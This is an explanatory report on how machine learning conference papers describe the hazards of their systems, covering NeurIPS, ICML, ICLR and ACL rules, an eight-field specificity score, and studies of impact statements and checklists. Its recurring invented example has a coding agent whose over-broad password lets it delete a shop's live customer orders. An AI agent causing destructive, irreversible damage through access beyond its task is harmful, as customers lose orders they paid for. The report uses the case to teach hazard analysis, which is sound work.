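# How specifically machine learning papers describe the hazards of their own systems

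## What conferences ask authors to say, and what makes a hazard statement specific

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at a few large, peer-reviewed annual conferences. In 2020 one of these, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), began requiring authors to write about the harm their work could do. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) now have their own rules on this. The rules differ considerably in how much authors must write and in what happens if they write nothing useful.

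Some authors reply with a stock sentence, while others describe a particular failure and the people it would harm. Only the second kind of reply is much help to someone deciding whether to run the system. Describing the difference requires a few terms from safety engineering.

### Hazard, trigger, harm and the rest

In an invented example, a shop asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input) to tidy up a test database. The agent's password also opens the live database, which holds customers' orders. This access is the hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. It can exist for months without causing any. Then an engineer leaves a configuration file pointing at the live database, and the agent runs its clean-up script there. The wrong setting is the trigger, the event or use that turns the hazard into harm. The harm is that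 three days of orders are lost and customers never get what they paid for.

Risk combines a hazard with the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm. The same password with too much access is a modest risk for a shop that backs up its orders every hour and a large one for a shop that never does. A safeguard makes the hazard less likely, as limiting the password to the test database does, or the harm less severe, as a backup does. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a safeguard. A shop that adds only the hourly backup can still lose up to an hour of orders.

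Conference organisers use these words more loosely. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* has a question on "potential risks", and its examples include disinformation, the environmental impact of training huge models, and privacy. Some of those are harms and some are uses that lead to harm. The checklist gives no likelihood for any of them, so they are not yet risks in the engineer's sense.

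### From a proposal to a checklist

In 2018, before the NeurIPS rule, the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed putting such questions into peer review across computing research. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proposal as requiring researchers to confront the negative impacts of their work during review. The hope was partly that researchers who had to think about a bad consequence might look for a way to prevent it or change the direction of their research.

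In early 2020, NeurIPS adopted a requirement that every submission include a section on the work's broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences for society. The organisers wanted authors to consider nefarious uses and the consequences of failure as well as useful products. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that very theoretical papers could state that the discussion did not apply to them, and that reviewers had to check whether the section was adequate but NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely because of it.

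Reviewers could also flag a submission for ethical review. The organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers. Thirteen papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove a problematic data set. So the section had some force in 2020, but only for a tiny number of papers. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of full submissions in 2020 at over 9,400.

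The NeurIPS rule was awkwardly timed from the start, because authors wrote the section when the project was already finished. A university's institutional review board assesses the risks to human subjects before a study begins, and funders read about impact, mostly the positive kind, in the grant application. Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS rule with both. It was much broader than the boards' remit, since it covered nearly all research and any later consequence, and unlike many funders, NeurIPS asked about bad consequences as well as good ones.

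The free-standing section lasted one year. Authors had told Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 programme, that they wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to put the discussion. The chairs made the impact statement part of a checklist, with other questions on reproducibility, limitations and research ethics. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable. A "no" was not grounds for rejection, and authors did not have to give a written reason or publish the completed checklist with the paper.

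The 2020 section did not count toward the page limit, but from 2021 authors had to fit any discussion of harm into the same pages as their results. This change probably mattered more than it appears to, even though the chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to spend the extra room on societal impacts. The chairs also narrowed the subject to negative impacts. Under NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), authors who identified such an impact were also supposed to discuss how to reduce it.

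### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS has since made its requirements stricter. NeurIPS (2026) includes a checklist in its paper template, now publishes the completed checklist with every accepted paper, and requires a reason of one or two sentences for each answer. It still doesn't require a section titled "broader impacts". ICML instead kept the free-standing statement. ICLR recommends an ethics statement but doesn't require one. The ACL conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, and use its single checklist.

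| Conference | What authors write | Compulsory? | Public? | Can it sink a paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist, with a question on impacts and one on safeguards | Yes | Yes, for accepted papers | A missing checklist can. A "no" generally cannot. The program chairs may reject on ethical grounds in extreme cases |
| ICML 2026 | Impact statement in a separate section | Yes, but a stock text is allowed | Yes, for accepted papers | The program chairs may reject on ethical grounds in extreme cases |
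| ICLR 2027 | Ethics statement of up to one page | No | Yes, for all submissions | Leaving it out cannot |
| ACL conferences (ACL Rolling Review) | Checklist, with a question on limitations and one on risks | Yes | Yes, for accepted papers since 2025 | Systematic gaps or misleading answers can. A "no" with a proper reason cannot |

The NeurIPS guidance is the most detailed of the four on how harm happens. NeurIPS tells authors to consider three routes: the technology works correctly in its intended use, it gives wrong results in its intended use, or somebody misuses it, deliberately or not. The shop's lost orders came by the second route, or arguably the third, since the failure began with the engineer's mistake. A separate question covers safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse.

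NeurIPS also asks authors to point out a harm only if there is a direct path to it from their work. Someone who improves the quality of generative models should mention that others could use them for deepfakes, but someone who improves a generic method for training neural networks need not mention that it would let people train deepfake models faster. This seems reasonable, but it leaves a lot to the author's judgement, since most authors can describe their work as generic.

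In the general NeurIPS instructions, "N/A" means either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available, but under the impact question it means that the work has no societal impact. A reader has to work out which meaning applies from the author's one or two sentences. NeurIPS also warns authors that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" to whether the claims match the results or whether others could reproduce the experiments, but it gives no such warning for the impact question.

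At ICML, the statement goes at the end of the paper, outside the page limit. If the consequences are the well-established ones of advancing the field, authors may copy a ready-made statement that acknowledges many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to think before they copy it, and reminds them that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper. In *Research Ethics*, ICML's organisers say they expect authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with a method or application, but they largely excuse authors from covering speculative uses of general-purpose methods.

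ICML sorts ethics flags into six categories, among them discrimination, legal compliance, and privacy and security. None is specifically about a system doing damage by accident, so a reviewer worried about the shop's orders would have to use another category, perhaps inappropriate applications. NeurIPS addresses accidents directly in its code of ethics, where it tells researchers to consider whether an application could open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents in the real world, and to take concrete steps against any such risks.

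ICLR asks the least of authors. They must all read and acknowledge its code of ethics, but those who see no ethical issue in their paper need not write an ethics statement, so a paper can leave out the harm its system could do. This rule is the same in the 2026 and 2027 author guides, but the rule on AI tools changed. Authors for 2026 had to describe an AI system's part in the work if it was significant, while all authors for 2027 must include a statement on AI use.

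Authors submitting to ACL conferences fill in the checklist as part of the submission form. For each "yes" they give the number of the section that contains the information, and for each "no" they give a reason. The organisers also expect the paper itself to discuss impacts and limitations, and they suggest that authors consider who might gain from the work while others lose. Since EMNLP 2025, they have printed the answers as an appendix to each accepted paper. They hoped that making the answers visible would lead people to think more carefully (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025).

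Conferences differ in how much of the review process they make public. ICML now publishes the original submission and reviews of every accepted paper alongside the final version, so readers can check whether an impact statement changed. But Nishi and colleagues point out that NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree. Among the three big general conferences, only ICLR releases everything, and it has the weakest requirement for impact statements.

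Under all four sets of rules, a paper risks rejection for a missing or misleading answer, or for a serious ethical objection. Reviewers may also count a vague answer against a paper, since each of the two checklists is a factor in the evaluation, but no conference lists vagueness as a ground for rejection.

### Limitations are something else

Both checklists have separate questions for limitations and impacts, but authors can easily answer one with material that belongs in the other. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) defines a limitation as a drawback in the design or execution of the research that may affect its findings. It defines a broader impact as a harm or other consequence for society that may follow once the findings are released. Harm to human subjects during the study belongs to a third category, research ethics.

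Suppose a team tests its coding agent only on small Python projects. That is a limitation, because the success rate may not hold for large projects or other languages. The deleted orders, by contrast, are an impact. Authors evidently mix the two, since Smith and colleagues took part of their list of common limitations from an analysis of the 2020 NeurIPS impact statements.

Limitations and hazards can overlap. If a paper reports that its agent deleted the wrong files in one of 200 runs, all on small projects, the limitation helps readers judge how far to trust that number. But "we tested only on small projects" does not describe a hazard by itself. It starts to do so when the paper adds what might go wrong on a large project and for whom.

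Smith and colleagues also cite Lingard and Watling's description of three ways in which researchers write about limitations. Some confess and ask for the reviewers' forgiveness, some mention a flaw only to dismiss it, and some reflect on how the flaw affects their results. The second approach also appears in impact statements, and ICML's ready-made text comes close to it.

### Eight fields, one point each

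The score below measures how specifically a text describes a hazard by counting how many of eight pieces of information it gives. It is a reading aid made for this report, based on the column headings of tables that safety engineers fill in. No conference has adopted it and nobody has validated it. The right-hand column continues the invented example of the shop, with invented numbers.

| Field | A text earns the point if it gives | The shop's coding agent |
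|---|---|---|
| Source | The part or property of the system that creates the hazard | The agent's password opens the live database |
| Trigger | The event or use that turns the hazard into harm | A configuration file points at the wrong database |
| Effect | The damage that follows | The agent deletes customers' orders |
| Who is affected | A group narrower than "users" or "society" | Customers with unfilled orders |
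| Likelihood | An estimate, or a reasoned comparison | 6 of 200 trial runs with the wrong setting |
| Severity | The size of the damage, or whether anyone can undo it | Up to an hour of orders, gone for good |
| Safeguard | A particular measure against the hazard | A password limited to the test database |
| Check | How somebody tested the safeguard, or would notice its failure | 200 more runs with the new password, no deletions |

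A hazard statement gets one point for each field that it answers clearly enough that the reader doesn't have to guess. Under likelihood, words like "may" and "could" get no point, while "rare, because it takes two separate mistakes" does. All fields count equally, which is crude, because measuring a failure rate takes weeks and naming an affected group takes a minute.

The conference guidance covers only some of these fields. The three NeurIPS routes to harm all describe triggers, the ACL advice to consider different stakeholders addresses who is affected, and both organisers encourage authors to discuss safeguards. Neither organiser asks authors to estimate how likely a harm is or how bad it would be, so an author can follow all the advice and still leave half the fields empty.

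Three impact statements from the first year of the NeurIPS rule illustrate the scoring. A paper on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward) mentions military use, and one on text generation mentions malicious actors. A third, on scheduling health workers' visits, mentions data entry errors and job losses. The scores below cover only these mentions as paraphrased here, so the full statements may score higher.

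| Field | Reinforcement learning | Text generation | Health-worker scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger | 1 (military use) | 1 (use by malicious actors) | 1 (data-entry errors) |
| Effect | 0 | 0 | 1 (lost jobs) |
| Who is affected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likelihood | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Military use" is enough for the trigger because it is a use that could turn a capability into harm. But it leaves open what the military would do with the method and to whom, and the phrase would fit thousands of other papers. "Malicious actors" is even less specific, since it identifies a kind of person but not what that person would do with the generated text. A stricter reader might not give it the point for the trigger.

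The scheduling paper is more specific because it considers a particular workplace, where someone types in the data and can make a mistake. Its two points come from different hazards, though. A data-entry error presumably leads to a bad schedule and perhaps a missed patient, while lost jobs follow from a scheduler that works well. The paper doesn't give both a trigger and an effect for either hazard. It is fairer to score each hazard in a text separately, and on that basis each of these gets one point.

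The text-generation paper could have been more specific with little effort. For example, it could have included this statement: "Our model writes product reviews that sound genuine. A dishonest seller could post thousands of them, and online shoppers would pay for goods that do not work." These two sentences fill the fields for source, trigger, effect and who is affected, in under thirty words and without new experiments. The other four fields are harder to fill. For instance, a serious estimate of likelihood usually requires trials, and a check requires a safeguard to test.

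### What a high score leaves open

A hazard statement's score depends little on its length. A full page on the history of bias in AI might get no points, while the invented sentences about fake reviews get four.

A specific statement can also be false. If the team with the coding agent made up its 200 trial runs, its statement would still score eight, while "this work may have negative consequences" scores zero even though it is true of nearly everything. Specificity does make a statement testable, since a reader can rerun 200 trials but has no way to test the vague sentence.

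A hazard statement can be specific without being complete. The shop's table is full but covers only one hazard. It leaves out other possible hazards, such as the agent sending customers' addresses to an outside service or installing a malicious software package. Eight points for one hazard can even mislead readers who take the detail as a sign that the authors looked for every hazard.

A hazard described in detail can also be a minor one. Prunkl and colleagues recount an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which nanoscience researchers had to attach a risk register to a grant application. Most wrote about fairly minor matters such as laboratory safety. Very few addressed effects on the environment, and none addressed future effects on society. A spilled solvent is easy to describe exactly, but "military use", which scores only one point, may well matter more.

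Two careful readers will sometimes score the same statement differently. In the scheduling example, one reader may assume the lost jobs are the health workers' and give a point for who is affected, where the table shows none. Another may argue that the source of the hazard in the second paper is obviously the text generator's ability to write text, which would give that paper the same score as the third. A reader might also count data-entry errors as a source instead of a trigger, which would not change the total.

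Even professionals disagree on judgements of this kind. Prunkl and colleagues note that institutional review boards reach quite different verdicts, although they assess harm to the people in a study, which is comparatively well defined. When Nishi and colleagues sorted resubmitted papers by hand, the four coders met regularly to keep their labels consistent. With the eight fields, a one-point difference between two statements is best treated as noise, but a statement scoring one and a statement scoring six would still differ despite most disagreements about single cells.

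## What the NeurIPS impact statements of 2020 and 2021 contain

A study in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examined 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 and found that discussion of negative impacts was extremely rare. Most people who had to write an impact statement for NeurIPS in 2020 therefore had few examples to follow.

Three groups of researchers have studied the impact statements, two for 2020 and one for 2021. NeurIPS has since changed its rules, so their figures are now historical. But 2020 is still the only year in which every NeurIPS author had to write a free-standing statement, and 2021 gives some idea of what authors do when the statement is optional.

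### All 1,898 statements of 2020

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. They used a program to extract the statements, and the conference supplied the subject area that each paper's authors had chosen on submission. Their analysis is mostly counting, and they note that a statement's length does not indicate its quality.

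The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences. A few very long statements pull up that average, and the median was 138 words. The shortest statements read "Not applicable" and the longest had 4,337 words. A careful author could fill all eight fields of the specificity score for one hazard in 138 words, so lack of space is a poor explanation for vague statements, especially in a year when the section did not count toward the page limit.

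To find out how many authors used the exemption for very theoretical or very general work, Ashurst and colleagues treated any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They classed 185 statements, 10% of the total, as opt-outs. Some were hard to classify, such as one that said its method "brings risk" without elaborating. The researchers marked 74 statements as ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The rate would have been 11% if they had counted all 74, and 7% if they had counted none.

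The other 90% did not necessarily say something useful about harm, because under the 60-word rule an 80-word explanation that the work was purely theoretical still counted as a statement.

The opt-out rate hardly varied by region or between universities and companies, but it varied a lot by subject. These are the areas with the highest and lowest rates:

| Subject area | Accepted papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
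|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Three quarters of the theorists wrote an impact statement even though NeurIPS had largely excused them from doing so. They may have found the exercise worthwhile or wanted to avoid annoying a reviewer, and the counts are compatible with either explanation.

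Statements on health applications averaged 265 words, while those on computer vision averaged 166, slightly below the mean for the whole conference. That is a little surprising, since computer vision can identify people on camera. Statements on natural language processing averaged 340 words, but the average falls to 223 without one paper whose statement was unusually long.

Authors also interpreted NeurIPS's request differently. Ashurst and colleagues found that some discussed only benefits, some considered only impacts that their paper introduced, and some looked only at immediate effects, in one case those of the next six months. Others wrote about reproducibility, which is unrelated to societal harm. A few went through the four bullet points in the NeurIPS template one by one. A missing hazard may therefore mean that the authors saw none, or that they didn't think it belonged in the section.

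### Counting words

The five most common words in the statements, excluding words like "the" and "and", were "learning", "work", "data", "models" and "applications". Ashurst and colleagues then picked out the words related to society. "Robust" and "robustness" appeared 569 times combined, "privacy" 403, "biases" 334, "bias" 307, "fairness" 243, "safety" 202, "malicious" 113 and "surveillance" 79.

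These are totals over all statements, so they only set an upper limit on how many statements used each word. "Safety" appeared in at most 202 statements, or 11%, and in fewer if some used it more than once. Several of the words are also ordinary technical vocabulary. "Adversarial" occurred 296 times, but it can describe an attacker or be part of "generative adversarial network", the name of a common technique for generating images. An author who writes "privacy" may be warning about a leak or promising to prevent one.

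The researchers used a similar method to see whether authors wrote more about good consequences than bad ones. They counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and excluded negated positive words. The average statement contained 4.6 positive synonyms and 3.6 negative ones. Ninety per cent of statements had at least one positive synonym, and 80% had at least one negative synonym. The average statement also contained 1.3 synonyms for "strength" and 0.6 for "limitation".

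Ashurst and colleagues rightly call this word count a crude proxy. Their own example is an author who writes that a method could help in healthcare, which the author surely means as a benefit, though the sentence contains no synonym for "positive". Similarly, "the patient goes home with the wrong dose" describes a clear harm but would probably add nothing to the negative count, while "there may be negative consequences" would add one. The method tends to miss the most specific statements because a concrete description of damage often doesn't need a word like "negative". Because the counts weren't divided by length, longer statements also weigh more heavily in the averages.

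The statements probably do lean positive, because people who read them instead of counting words had the same impression. The size of the gap means very little, though.

### Three hundred statements, read closely

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), by Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos, is a thematic analysis of a sample of 300 statements from 2020. The three researchers read the statements, noted recurring ideas and sorted the statements under them. Ashurst and colleagues call the paper the most significant study of the final statements up to that time.

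Some of their themes concern the way authors express a consequence. Valence is whether the consequence is good or bad. Orientation is whether it affects society or only the technical field, as when a paper's main "impact" is that other researchers can train models faster. Specificity is how concretely the author describes it, and uncertainty is how sure the author sounds. On valence, they found authors who left out negative impacts, authors who stated that there were none, and authors who dealt with them in a brief mention. Other themes cover the authors' recommendations for reducing harm and the kinds of impact they wrote about. Ashurst and colleagues quote these shares for the kinds of impact:

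| Kind of impact | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Bias | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Labor | 6% |

The privacy figure is reasonably consistent with the word count, since 403 occurrences could come from at most 21% of all statements. But the shares include good impacts as well as bad ones. The robustness and reliability category, for example, covers both promises of a more reliable classifier and warnings about an unreliable one, so the table doesn't show that a fifth of authors warned that their system might fail.

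In the best-known study of impact statements, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos describe mentions of hazards that range from vague to quite specific, but they don't count how many statements were vague and how many were specific.

Later writers have sometimes added a frequency that the study does not report. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites it for the claim that impact statements "often" fail to address negative consequences and keep to remarks that are "high-level, abstract, or vague". This may well be true, since it fits with how short the statements are, and reading a handful of them leaves much the same impression.

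### The longest statement

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, presented GPT-3, a text-generating model with 175 billion parameters that was far larger than its predecessors. The paper's impact section is an outlier in length among the papers on language. It runs to 4,337 words, about 31 times the median, and covers misuse, bias and energy use.

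To assess misuse, the authors borrowed a procedure from computer security in which they identified threats and their possible impacts, assessed how likely they were, and combined likelihood and impact into a risk. They listed misuses such as phishing, spam and fraudulent essays. They monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics and computer fraud, and found plenty of talk about misuse after the release of the previous model, GPT-2, but few experiments and no successful deployments since. They also asked professional threat analysts about better-equipped attackers, such as groups working for a state, and the analysts had noticed no change in those groups' operations. The authors concluded that the threat from attackers of low or moderate skill was "not immediate", but that a more reliable model could change this.

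The conclusion is a reasoned estimate of likelihood, presented with its evidence and a condition under which it would no longer hold. A statement such as "malicious actors could misuse our model" includes none of these. Readers can still disagree with the conclusion, and searching public forums is a poor way to find attackers who keep quiet.

The part on bias contains experiments. In one, the researchers gave the model openings like "The detective was a" and measured how likely it was to continue with a word for a man or for a woman. Of the 388 occupations they tried, 83% leaned male. They also computed an average over the occupations,

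$$\frac{1}{n}\sum \log\frac{P(\text{female}\mid\text{context})}{P(\text{male}\mid\text{context})}$$

which is zero when the model has no lean and negative when it leans male. It came to −1.11. When they changed the opening to "The competent detective was a", and did the same for the other occupations, the average fell to −2.14, while "incompetent" left it nearly where it was, at −1.15. If these are natural logarithms, a male continuation was typically about three times as likely as a female one in the plain version and more than eight times as likely in the "competent" version.

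"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, reports tests of how the model writes about race and religion. In five of the seven model sizes tested, the words that appeared with "Black" had a lower sentiment score than those for any other racial group. Words such as "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. The paper notes that the prompts steered the model toward these subjects, so the tests don't show how often such text would appear in normal use.

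The section covers energy in less detail. It reports that training took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing power but doesn't convert this into energy. It gives an energy figure only for generating text, around 0.4 kilowatt-hours per 100 pages, which makes the model look more efficient than a training figure would.

On the eight-field score, misuse and bias each get roughly half the points, with none for severity, a safeguard or a check on a safeguard. The authors hoped to work on mitigation later and commented only briefly on how one might reduce bias. Their first sentence lists code auto-completion among the benefits of language models, but they don't discuss what happens when the code is wrong.

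One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) wrote that its broader impact section could have made "a great NeurIPS paper in itself". Another wanted more of the section in the main text, if necessary in place of some experimental results. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards.

This was thorough engagement by the standards of 2020, and it took a lot of work. In their list of contributions, Brown and colleagues credit one person with the fairness analysis, another with the threat analysis, and a third with leading the work on ethical impacts. Few university groups could spare three people for this. The example shows that a free-text section can describe a hazard well when somebody does the research for it, but it isn't much of a guide to what other papers wrote under the rule.

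### 2021, when authors could leave it out

Papers in 2021 no longer needed a separate section on impact, so Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) first had to find the statements for their study, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*. Their program searched each accepted paper and its appendix for five phrases, such as "broader impact" and "negative impact", and extracted the text from the matching phrase to the next section heading.

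The program found a statement in 768 papers, or 32.9%. To check whether it had missed any, the researchers read 12 of the 1,566 papers in which it had found nothing. None of them discussed impacts on society, but 12 is a small sample. If one in five of the 1,566 papers had discussed impacts in other words, a random 12 would still include none of those papers about 7% of the time, and the true share would be 46% instead of 33%. Even then, most papers would have left the discussion out.

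Liu and colleagues then drew a random sample of 231 statements and coded it. They had worked out their categories by reading 340 statements together beforehand. A statement could fall into several categories or none, and these are the ones for which they give counts:

| What the authors do | Statements, out of 231 |
|---|---|
| Emphasise benefits | 84 |
| Warn about use in the wrong task or setting | 41 |
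| Mention malicious users | 33 |
| Propose a safeguard | 26 |
| Trace harm to biased data or a flawed earlier model | 23 |
| State that theoretical work has no impact on society | 18 |
| Put a safeguard in place | 5 |

The top row shows that more than a third of the statements dwelt on positive impacts, even though NeurIPS had asked only about negative ones. Most of these statements also described some harm. In two, the authors claimed that the benefits would outweigh the harms. NeurIPS now asks about both positive and negative impacts again, as the checklist printed in *Express Language Modeling* (2026) shows, so the same count on recent papers would no longer measure how many authors went beyond the question.

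The 33 statements on malicious users, 14% of the sample, often mention deepfakes, fake news and invasive surveillance. Liu and colleagues report that authors repeatedly cite a small set of harms, though these vary enormously in severity, and one paper mentions biochemical weapons. Authors may have taken some of these examples from the instructions. The 2021 checklist included examples of negative impacts, and the current one lists disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance first. If the earlier wording was similar, a statement about deepfakes is weak evidence that its authors thought about their own system.

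Warnings about misapplication were more common, at 18%, and potentially more useful, since they deal with well-meaning people who use the system in the wrong place. But they are often incomplete. One paper on removing noise from images warned that noise in real environments might not follow the distribution that the method assumes. This identifies a trigger, or part of one, but the authors don't say what the images are for or who suffers when the method fails. The sentence therefore describes a limitation, and readers have to work out the hazard themselves. The 23 statements about bad input are similarly weak, because the warning that a model is only as good as its data applies to every model in the proceedings.

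Only 11% of the statements proposed a safeguard, and only 2.2% described one already in place. The 11% includes both concrete and vague proposals. A paper on training with hospital data listed particular settings, such as a deeper network, that make it harder for an attacker to recover private information. Another paper raised the risk that somebody could use its algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them, and then asked people to ensure that nobody uses it for anything harmful. One of the five papers with a safeguard in place had designed an approximation that reduces the computation, and therefore the environmental impact, of training a large model.

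If the sample is typical, about 17 of the 2,334 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2021 described in their impact statement a safeguard that the authors had built. The real number of safeguards was probably higher, because authors may have described others in the body of the paper, where the coders would not have seen them.

Many authors left the problem to somebody else, and Liu and colleagues found three usual ways of doing so. Some authors told practitioners to take care, without telling them what to take care about. Some wrote that their method shared the known problems of its subfield and added no new ones, as a paper on clustering did for fairness and privacy. Others left the matter to future work. The researchers write that authors who point to their subfield are partly defending the paper and partly shedding responsibility for reducing the harm. The charge of shedding responsibility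 seems a bit harsh for the clustering paper, since a method that speeds up a standard technique may have no hazards of its own. Their criticism of the advice to practitioners is harder to answer, because somebody who built a system knows better than its users where it fails, and telling them to be careful doesn't pass on that knowledge.

### How far the two years can be compared

The share of accepted papers that discussed impact fell from 90% in 2020 to about a third in 2021. The 2021 figure includes papers stating that theory has no impact, many of which would have counted as opt-outs in 2020. Without these papers, the 2021 share would be closer to 30%.

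The new rule is by far the most likely cause of a drop that large in one year, but it is less clear which part of the rule caused it. NeurIPS simultaneously made the discussion optional, stopped asking for a separate section and began to count the text toward the page limit. An author who left out the statement may have had nothing to say, or may have needed the half page for another experiment. The median length weakly supports the second explanation. It was 113 words for statements in the main text in 2021, compared with 138 for all statements in 2020, even though the 2020 figure includes the two-word statements.

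Theorists were probably not the only ones who left out statements in 2021. A fair number of authors in fields like vision, language and robotics must have done so too. Liu and colleagues do not break their figures down by subject, but the 2020 data allow a rough estimate. Theory, optimization and algorithms made up 43% of the papers that year. If the mix was the same in 2021 and none of those papers had a statement, then a third of all papers had one and the remaining 24% were more applied papers without one. That 24% falls to about 11% if the program missed as many statements as it plausibly could have.

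These studies don't show whether the statements got better or worse between 2020 and 2021. Those who wrote one in 2021 had mostly chosen to, so they were probably more interested in the task, and their statements could look better than the 2020 ones even if nobody had improved. The studies also used different coding schemes. One found that 90% of the 2020 statements contained a positive word, and another that 36% of the 2021 sample emphasised benefits, but these figures don't show that authors became less upbeat. Neither year has a count of how many statements were specific.

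Both sets also include only accepted papers, which in 2020 were about a fifth of submissions. Nobody knows how the rejected papers described their hazards. Weak papers may have had careless statements, but papers that worried reviewers on ethical grounds may have had unusually frank ones. Leaving out rejected papers probably matters little for the fall from 90% to a third, since NeurIPS did not reject papers for lacking a statement in 2021. It matters more for the content of the statements. The researchers worked from the final versions, which authors could revise after seeing their reviews, so reviewers may have suggested some of the good descriptions of hazards.

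## What checklists and compulsory sections produce

When NeurIPS made the discussion of impact optional in 2021, most authors stopped writing one. The ACL conferences instead began requiring a related section, on limitations, in every accepted paper from late 2022. In 2025 one of them, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), also published its authors' completed checklists. The same 3,214 papers therefore show how authors respond to both a compulsory section and a checklist.

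### Nearly everyone writes a compulsory section

In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and EMNLP papers of 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had such a section while it was voluntary. At EMNLP 2022, the first of these conferences to require one, 97.8% had it, and by EMNLP 2025 every paper did. The researchers checked by hand the papers in which their program had found no section. Of nearly 16,000 papers accepted under the requirement, 50 discussed limitations under another heading and only 45 left them out.

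The rule seems to be the only plausible cause of such a large jump. The fall at NeurIPS in 2021 is harder to explain, because the page limit may have contributed as well as the freedom to leave the discussion out.

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) found that only 37 of 133 papers (28%) at the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR) used an optional extra page for ethics. The page took no space from the rest of the paper, yet the share was close to the NeurIPS figure for 2021, which suggests that the page limit wasn't the main problem. At New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME), where an ethics statement is compulsory, 49 of the 50 papers that mentioned AI had one.

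Authors who include a limitations section or an ethics or impact statement tend to write about a paragraph. The median limitations section at EMNLP 2025 had 139 words and the median ISMIR ethics statement had 148, similar in length to the NeurIPS impact statements of 2020. At ACL, the median fell from about 172 words in the last voluntary limitations sections to 138 in the first compulsory ones, presumably because authors who chose to write one had more to say.

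### The risk question at EMNLP

The ACL checklist has five parent questions and 18 sub-questions. One parent question is whether the authors used human annotators or human subjects. If they answer "yes", they must also answer five sub-questions on matters such as pay and consent. As usual, they must back up each "yes" or "no", but they don't have to back up "not applicable". If they answer "no" or "not applicable" to the parent question, they don't have to give reasons for any of its sub-questions.

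Every author must answer two of the sub-questions. One is about limitations, and the other is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?"

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected all 73,922 checklist answers from EMNLP 2025. They used a language model to read the forms and found three errors when they checked 2,911 items by hand. Their main analysis covers the 1,809 papers in the main track, the more selective of the two tracks. They report that 53% of authors dismissed the risk question, that the answer was "no" for 223 papers, and that 17.1% of those "no" answers came without a reason. The other figures below are calculated by subtraction.

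| Answer to the risk question | Main-track papers | Share | What authors must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | about 850 | 47% | A section number |
| No, with a reason | about 185 | 10% | A reason |
| No, with the reason left blank | about 38 | 2% | A reason |
| Not applicable | about 735 | 41% | Nothing |

Most of the 53% is therefore "not applicable" answers. The share of "no" answers, 12%, is close to the average of 11% for the whole checklist. In about 43% of the papers, the authors either chose the answer that needs no explanation or left the explanation out, so a reader of those forms can't tell whether they looked for risks.

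"Dismissed" is too strong a word for some of these authors. A new method for splitting sentences into words may have no risk worth a paragraph. Jinnath and Zhao also say that authors who answered "no" claimed their work carries no risks, but the question was only whether they had discussed any. Answering "no" is more candid than answering "not applicable", though the form makes it more work.

NeurIPS requires a reason even for "not applicable", but a reason can satisfy the rule without containing much. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) says only that its authors do not believe the work has "direct societal impacts". Under the code of ethics, it says: "Nothing was harmed in the process of writing this paper." That may be a joke, but it addresses only the writing of the paper, while the NeurIPS code also covers the consequences of the research.

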